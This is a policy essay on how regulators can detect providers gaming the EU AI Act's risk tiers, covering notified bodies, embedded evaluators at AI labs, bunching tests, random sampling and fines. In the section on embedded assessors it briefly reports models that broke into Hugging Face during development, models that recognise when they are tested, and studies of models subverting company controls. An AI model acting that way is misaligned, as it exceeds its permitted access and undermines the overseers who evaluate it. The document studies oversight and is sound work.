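Notified bodies do little to prevent the most important kind of gaming here, which is labelling a high-risk system exempt. They check whether systems labelled high-risk meet the requirements, but nobody sends them systems labelled exempt. If the Act required a notified body for every high-risk system, the high-risk label would cost more and providers would have a stronger reason to avoid it.

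The provider also chooses the notified body and pays it. The Act requires the body to be independent of the provider and its competitors, but Gujarat had formal safeguards too. In Europe, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2017 that, under the rules of the time, notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices. Legislators have since required surprise audits of medical device makers at least once every five years.

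Notified bodies are also slow to build up. When the EU's current medical device law began to apply in May 2021, there were only about 20. In 2023 legislators postponed deadlines for existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, largely because manufacturers could not get assessments in time. There are now about 50 notified bodies for medical devices. The AI Act could have the same shortage, because organisations that might assess AI can expect little work before December 2027 and so have little reason to seek approval early.

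Authorities short of inspectors would do best to check a sample of registered exemptions, which would also avoid most of the bottleneck. Suppose providers register 2,000 exemptions a year and the authority sends an assessor of its own choosing to a random 20% of them, at €3,000 a visit. This would cost €1.2 million, or €600 per registered exemption if providers share the cost through a levy. That is six times the estimated cost of registration but a small fraction of the roughly €40,000 that an exemption may save. The product stays on sale during the check, so the provider loses no time.

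Some evidence from Gujarat also suggests that checking a sample of firms can improve reporting on firms outside it. Auditors reported more accurately on plants under the old system after a college had recently re-measured another plant they audited. Duflo and colleagues treat this finding as tentative, but law firms and consultants that prepare exemption papers for many AI providers might likewise become more accurate after a check on one of their clients.

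### Asking the regulator first

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring, lending and transport. A company must consider before launch whether its system qualifies, and it may ask the Minister of Science and ICT, who can consult an expert committee, to confirm the answer. The minister is a public authority with no fee to lose and, unlike notified bodies in the EU, decides the classification itself.

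The weakness is that asking is optional. Suppose a company with €20 million in turnover thinks there is a 30% chance that its system belongs in the strict tier, where compliance would cost €40,000. Complying without asking would cost the full €40,000. Asking, and complying only if the answer is yes, would cost €12,000 on average. Taking the lighter label without asking would cost €3,000 on average if the authority inspects one system in ten, always recognises a wrong label, and then fines the company €60,000 and makes it comply.

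A cautious company therefore saves a lot by asking for advance confirmation of its risk tier, but a company willing to take a chance has no reason to ask. Advance confirmation will mostly reduce unnecessary compliance, which is worthwhile because honest providers classify their systems too high as well as too low. It will not attract the firms that are gaming their classifications.

Korea's penalties give companies even less reason to ask for an official answer as a precaution. The largest administrative fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A company that expects no fine gains little legal protection from an official answer, though it might still want one to show to customers.

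Legislators could strengthen the incentive to ask for confirmation by letting the authority consider, when it sets a fine, whether the provider failed to ask in a doubtful case. If confirmation was quick and cheap, the provider would have a much weaker excuse for misreading the law. Penalizing providers for not asking would be unfair if answers took months, so the law would need to set a deadline for replies, after which the provider could rely on its own reading until the authority answered.

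A confirmation also covers only the product as the company described it. A provider could submit its CV tool as a searchable database, receive a favourable answer and then sell a version that ranks people. The confirmation should therefore lapse when the product changes, and the authority should be able to test the product as well as read the application.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Outside checks of the most capable general-purpose models may miss too much. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during development, so testing the final version could not have caught the incident. The risk also depends on a company's procedures, which a test of the model cannot reveal, and some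 models recognise when someone is testing them.

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic began in October with METR, a non-profit that assesses advanced models, and OpenAI announced pilots in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ considerably. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of Transluce, a non-profit research lab, at OpenAI.

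| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like", for a team of six | Selected models, evaluations and transcripts, for six weeks |
| Money | Evaluators should not depend financially on Anthropic or hold its shares | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and workspace |
| Publication | METR publishes its results and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls the text but cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
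| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI sees the report first and can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |

The Anthropic terms come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The OpenAI terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce is unusually frank there about the limits, saying that its access is not comparable to an employee's, that OpenAI must approve its staff, and that OpenAI decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

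Other assessors at OpenAI work under different terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the company's controls. The team's access is limited to an agreed scope, but OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

In the commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but says the pilots fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to grant employee-level access. The terms are still better than those of a few months earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before it was published. A company has less control over a report's conclusions if it can only redact the report than if it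 can withhold approval.

Compared with Gujarat, these arrangements remove the assessor's dependence on fees but not its dependence on being chosen again. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI. But OpenAI picked its assessors, and both sides intend to follow the pilot with a broader one in early 2027, so an assessor that hopes to be invited back has some reason to keep the company content. Outside assessors could also have commercial ties to the companies they assess. Accenture, one of Anthropic's other evaluators, has a partnership with Anthropic to sell services that use Claude.

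OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods, which should limit such ties. A regulator could go further by choosing the assessors and paying them from a levy on developers. Random assignment would achieve less than it did in Gujarat because only a few organisations have the necessary skills. Assessors would also need more time to learn a company's systems than yearly rotation allows, a problem Duflo and colleagues foresaw for financial audits. Even without rotation, a developer would have less influence over an assessor it could not dismiss.

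Confidentiality is the developers' main reason for limiting publication. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. It addresses this by letting evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. That works only if readers can tell when a redaction has affected a conclusion, which Transluce's agreement allows it to say. Transluce will also send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee oversees OpenAI but is not a public authority, so a regulator would have to obtain the full findings separately.

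Outside reviewers who read confidential documents can add detail to a company's public claims. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Doubling the pace of progress is one way to cross the company's threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts METR's finding that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

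The public statement was not false, and Anthropic may have been right that it had not crossed the threshold. But METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and nobody without access to the private report could have known how close the figure was to two. Brinsa complains that redactions still left the public with METR's verdict and little of the evidence. Even so, METR's review showed that the classification depended on a margin smaller than the likely error in the estimate.

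### Grading how much a check proves

"Independently assessed" can mean anything from an afternoon reading a company's documents to months working in its offices. Financial auditors address this ambiguity with two standard levels of assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor makes modest enquiries and reports finding nothing to suggest that a statement is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to say positively that the statement is right in all important respects.

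*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a similar scale for AI developers. Its four levels range from a time-limited audit to continuous checks meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state why it believes its models are safe, and that evaluators try to verify or disprove each claim. The two proposals can be combined, because an auditor can verify some claims to a higher level of assurance than others.

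Graded levels would let legislators require more thorough checks where a false label could do more harm. For an exemption under the AI Act filter, an assessor might spend a day using the product and comparing it with the provider's advertising. If a developer says that its model falls below a dangerous capability level, the assessor would need the version without safeguards, the earlier test results and enough time to run new tests. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

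A scale also creates new boundaries to game. A company with the lowest level of assurance could advertise its model as "independently audited", much as fund managers replaced "ESG" with "Screened". To prevent this, a regulator could require anyone who mentions an audit to state the audit's level, who chose and paid the auditor, and what the auditor asked to see but was not shown. Transluce already plans to document its working conditions at OpenAI against a published standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If every assessor had to do the same, a customer could tell a six-week review of selected models from a report by a resident team.

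## Finding gaming once the rules apply

Authorities will mostly have to look for false labels after AI systems go on sale. A small authority can cover a large market if it checks the EU register for unusual patterns, reviews a random sample and saves full investigations for the cases these steps turn up. Providers will start to fill the register around December 2027, when the duties for listed uses begin, so authorities have about a year to prepare.

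### Who will do the checking

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, and the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Regulated products and critical infrastructure are among the exceptions. If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, but a national authority would supervise a start-up's tool based on the same model. A national authority that has suspicions about a system the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

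EU countries had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and most missed the deadline. ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025) found that the European Commission's official list included seven of the 27 countries that September. Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) counted eight in March 2026. The Commission's list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, marked three of its eight entries as awaiting a final national decision.

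By 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, nine countries had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that assess high-risk systems. Twelve had named one of the two or had plans under way, and six had named neither. France, Germany and the Netherlands were still working on their legislation.

A later count is more encouraging but less strict. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) maps 72 bodies with a role under the Act in 30 European countries, 41 of them market surveillance authorities. It counts Austria, Belgium and Estonia as having a central authority, although the Future of Life Institute had found in June that none of them had appointed one. Some may have done so over the summer, but a sixth of the mapping's entries are not based directly on a primary legal source.

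Even a formal appointment can leave gaps. The Future of Life Institute counts Denmark among the nine countries it lists as complete because of a law in force since August 2025. A year later, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that Denmark had no national supervisor or complaint route. Both could be right if the 2025 law covered only the duties in force at the time.

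None of these counts includes staff, and an authority without staff cannot enforce the rules. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the AI Office unit that polices the most advanced models at 36 people. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Commission can start legal proceedings against a country that names no authority, but that would not produce trained inspectors by December 2027.

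### Reading the register

An authority can start with registration data. Under the AI Act, providers must register both their high-risk systems and those they exempt under the filter, so the authority can calculate an exemption rate for each sector and provider. If providers exempt 40% of registered hiring systems overall, a company with ten such systems would exempt nine or more by chance only about once in 600 cases. But among 500 companies of that size, about one would do so by chance, and a company that sells only interview schedulers would legitimately have a rate that high. A high rate is therefore a reason to read the company's entries before deciding whether to open a case.

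It also helps to search for reused wording. If 30 companies describe their systems with the same sentence, they probably share a law firm or consultant. Their entries may all be correct, but checking that sentence once would test all 30 claims.

Authorities should save a dated copy of the register every week, because providers must keep their entries up to date and will overwrite old ones. Journalists spotted the downgrades at the US Department of Homeland Security by comparing its inventory with an earlier version.

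Dated copies also help an authority interpret a wave of relabelling. When the Commission publishes its final guidelines, many providers will change their entries for good reasons. But suppose the guidelines narrow the "preparatory task" condition, and a provider then claims a "narrow procedural task" without changing the stated purpose. The provider has kept the exemption by changing its justification, and that change deserves a closer look than a move to the high-risk tier.

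To find providers that never registered, an authority needs a list compiled from sources outside the register, such as exhibitors at trade fairs, winners of public contracts and companies that advertise software to "find your best candidates". If 200 companies sell hiring software in a country and 120 appear in the register, the authority can write to the other 80 and ask what their software tells an employer about each applicant. Many will give answers that justify not registering. A company that gives a misleading answer commits a separate offence, which may be easier to prove than a wrong classification.

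### Testing for bunching

Where a tier depends on a numerical threshold, an authority can test for bunching. Economists developed the method to study how taxpayers respond to tax thresholds. They sort cases into bands of equal width, set aside the bands next to the threshold and fit a smooth curve to the rest. The curve estimates how many cases the omitted bands would hold if nobody had reacted to the threshold, and bunching is the excess over that estimate on the favourable side.

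Suppose a law gives each system a risk score, as Canada's does, and heavier duties start at 50%. An authority has the scores of 641 systems:

| Risk score | Systems observed | Fitted line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30% | 102 | 100 | +2 |
| 30–35% | 89 | 92 | −3 |
| 35–40% | 83 | 84 | −1 |
| 40–45% | 78 | 76 | +2 |
| 45–50% (left out of the fit) | 96 | 68 | +28 |
| 50–55% (left out of the fit) | 33 | 60 | −27 |
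| 55–60% | 54 | 52 | +2 |
| 60–65% | 43 | 44 | −1 |
| 65–70% | 33 | 36 | −3 |
| 70–75% | 30 | 28 | +2 |

A straight line that falls by eight systems per band fits the outer bands well. It predicts 68 systems just below the threshold, but there are 96. Chance variation in such a count is about the square root of 68, or eight, so an excess of 28 is unlikely to be luck. The band just above the threshold has 27 fewer systems than the line predicts, which suggests that the extra systems came from there.

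The test does not show which systems moved, or whether their owners added real safeguards or only changed their answers. About 68 of the 96 systems in that band would have been there anyway, so one picked at random has a 29% chance of having moved. The authority should inspect this band first and ask what changed.

It should also repeat the test at 40% and 60%, where no duties begin. If an excess appears there too, the cause is probably a preference for round numbers or a badly fitting curve. It should choose the bands and the curve before examining the data, because a different choice can create or hide an excess.

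There are too few large AI models for this test. Suppose developers have trained 40 models with between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, with about four in each of ten equal bands on a logarithmic scale. If three developers trim their training runs to stay under 10^25, the band just below the threshold holds seven models, but chance alone would put seven or more there about one time in nine. Each band also spans a factor of only about 1.6, so an honest 30% error in a compute estimate could put a model in the wrong one. With so few models, the AI Office would do better to read each developer's compute records.

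An authority has even less to work with at the boundary of the high-risk tier, because that boundary is defined in words and there is no scale on which to count systems.

### Checking a random sample

A provider who copies the phrasing of honest entries will look normal in the register, so the authority needs some checks that do not depend on suspicion.

If 5% of systems carry the wrong label, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error, because the chance that all 59 are correctly labelled is 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8%. The size of the register hardly matters unless it is small. If 10 of 200 systems are wrongly labelled, 51 checks give the same chance of finding an error. If only 1% of labels in a large register are wrong, the authority needs 299 checks.

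Finding no errors in a sample of 59 labels is good evidence that fewer than about 5% of all labels are wrong. If the sample does contain errors, it gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. For example, three errors in 59 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 14%.

Deterring gaming takes many more checks than detecting it. The €20 million provider in the earlier example, which saves €40,000 with a false label, breaks even at a 6.7% chance of detection under the maximum fine. In a market of 10,000 systems, the authority would have to check about 670 to reach that chance. The table adds less favourable cases and assumes that a check takes three working days and an inspector works 220 days a year.

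| Fine imposed | Wrong labels a check catches | Checks needed | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | All | 670 | 9 |
| Maximum | Half | 1,330 | 18 |
| A tenth of the maximum | All | 6,670 | 91 |
| A tenth of the maximum | Half | More than 10,000 | – |

The authority has more chances to catch a product that stays on sale longer. If a product stays on sale for five years and the authority draws a new sample every year, about 140 checks a year give the same 6.7% chance of catching it at some point. The AI Office can still act against a provider it supervises up to five years after the infringement ends.

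The law seems to allow random checks. Under the amended text that Osborne Clarke marked up, an authority needs "sufficient reason" to open a formal evaluation of an exempted system. A separate paragraph lets it make "appropriate checks" using the register and does not mention suspicion. A problem found in a random check can then be the reason for an evaluation.

Inspectors can look for gaming by testing the product as well as checking the paperwork. EU market surveillance law lets them buy samples under a cover identity. If a maker calls its CV database a plain search tool, an inspector could load 40 invented CVs in a known order and search for one skill. If the results appear in a different order, or include applicants who never mentioned the skill, the software is probably evaluating people.

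Authorities also need to know how many wrong labels their own checks miss. New York's Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations where the city had found one. An authority can measure its miss rate by slipping 20 files whose correct tier it already knows into its inspectors' workload.

The authority should spend its remaining staff time checking cases that show warning signs, and compare the results with those from the random sample. If the targeted checks find wrong labels in 20% of cases and the random ones in 5%, the warning signs work. If both find 5%, the signs do no better than random selection and the authority needs different ones.

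### Reclassifying a system

Article 80 of the AI Act governs systems that a provider has exempted under the filter. The authority evaluates the system against the filter's conditions and the Commission's guidelines. If it concludes that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to meet the high-risk duties by a date it sets, and the provider must correct the system everywhere in the EU. If people use the system in other countries, the authority informs the Commission and the other national authorities.

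A provider that misses the deadline faces a fine, and the authority must restrict the product or take it off the national market. The Commission and the other countries then have three months to object. If nobody objects, the measure stands and the other authorities must follow it; otherwise, the Commission has six months to decide. A well-prepared case by capable inspectors in one country can therefore remove a product from countries that lack such inspectors.

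The article applies only to exemptions claimed under the filter, so it does not cover a provider that says its system was never on the list. The authority can instead treat the missing registration or technical documentation as a breach under Article 83, order the provider to supply it and restrict the product if the provider refuses. But it must first prove that the system is high-risk, without a written assessment from the provider to test. The Act gives authorities full access to the training data and documentation of high-risk systems, so a provider may also resist a request for evidence by saying that its system is not high-risk. The authority can then fall back on its general powers over products, which do not depend on the tier.

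### Designating a model

The Commission can decide the tier of a general-purpose model itself, including after a warning from its scientific panel, which has 60 members and first met in 2026. After a warning, the AI Office can request the provider's documentation. If the documentation is not enough to determine whether the provider has complied, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code.

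The Commission can designate a model without showing that its provider broke a rule. This makes designation the right tool for a model trained just under 10^25 FLOP, whose provider has done nothing that deserves a fine. A provider that crossed the threshold without notifying the Commission has broken the law and can face both designation and a fine. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

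The AI Office has begun to collect evidence. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, concludes that the Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria.

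Providers' answers to such requests are still their own statements. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November open letter in which three civil-society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their compute use and test results. A team of 36 could do that for a handful of models near the threshold, but probably not for every model on the market.

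### What complaints and whistleblowers add

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take complaints into account in its work. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the AI Office's online complaint tool, its secure tool for whistleblowers and its channel for companies that build products on someone else's model.

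People harmed by a false label are badly placed to use these tools. The Act gives a person the right to an explanation when an employer or a bank relies on a listed high-risk system for a decision with serious effects. If the provider has exempted the system, the employer will probably refuse to explain, and a rejected applicant will have little to put in a complaint. Every EU country has named bodies that protect fundamental rights, and these can request documents about high-risk systems, but only through the market surveillance authority, which some countries have yet to appoint.

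Competitors may be the best source of complaints. A company that paid €40,000 to comply has a motive to report a rival that did not, and it knows what such software does. It also has a motive to exaggerate, so an authority should treat its complaint as a reason to test the rival's product.

Whistleblowers can supply evidence that product testing cannot, such as a message from a sales director asking for a description that "keeps us off the list". EU law protects employees and contractors who report breaches of the Act from retaliation. An authority can encourage whistleblowers by naming the kinds of documents it needs and answering quickly.

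### Telling error from intent

Under Article 80, a provider that misread the rules must correct its system and faces a fine under that article only if it fails to do so in time. A provider that misclassified its system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk duties faces a fine even if it then complies. To impose that fine, the authority has to establish the provider's purpose, which providers rarely put in writing.

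A regulator can look for behaviour that a mistake would not explain. A provider may describe its product as a sorting tool in the register and as a ranking tool in sales meetings. It may have rewritten the stated purpose after a lawyer warned it about the tier, without changing the software. Or its errors may all favour the lighter tier.

No single sign is enough to prove gaming, because honest firms also keep inconsistent records. Suppose that one wrong label in five is deliberate, and that the register contradicts the sales material in 60% of deliberate cases and 10% of honest ones. A provider with such a contradiction is then 60% likely to have acted deliberately. Suppose also that providers who mislabel deliberately are five times as likely as honest ones to have rewritten a system's stated purpose without changing its software. If the provider has done this too, the probability rises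 to 88%, as long as the two signs are independent. These figures are invented, but with real ones a regulator would probably still need at least two separate signs before imposing a fine.

Correction without a fine would be too lenient if it were available to every provider. If an authority only ordered the firms it caught to comply, the €20 million provider would keep its €40,000 unless it was checked, and then it would pay only what it already owed. On average, it would gain from a false label at any rate of checking below 100%.

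An authority can avoid this by letting providers correct an error without a fine only if they come forward before the authority contacts them, or hold a dated assessment that discusses the doubtful point and matches the product. Providers that are gaming the rules would find either condition hard to meet. The authority can also charge for the check. The AI Office may recover its full enforcement costs from a provider in breach, and EU countries can give their own authorities the same power. A €3,000 bill gives an honest firm a reason to be careful without treating it as a cheat. After a written correction, a provider can no longer plausibly call the same error in its next product a misunderstanding.
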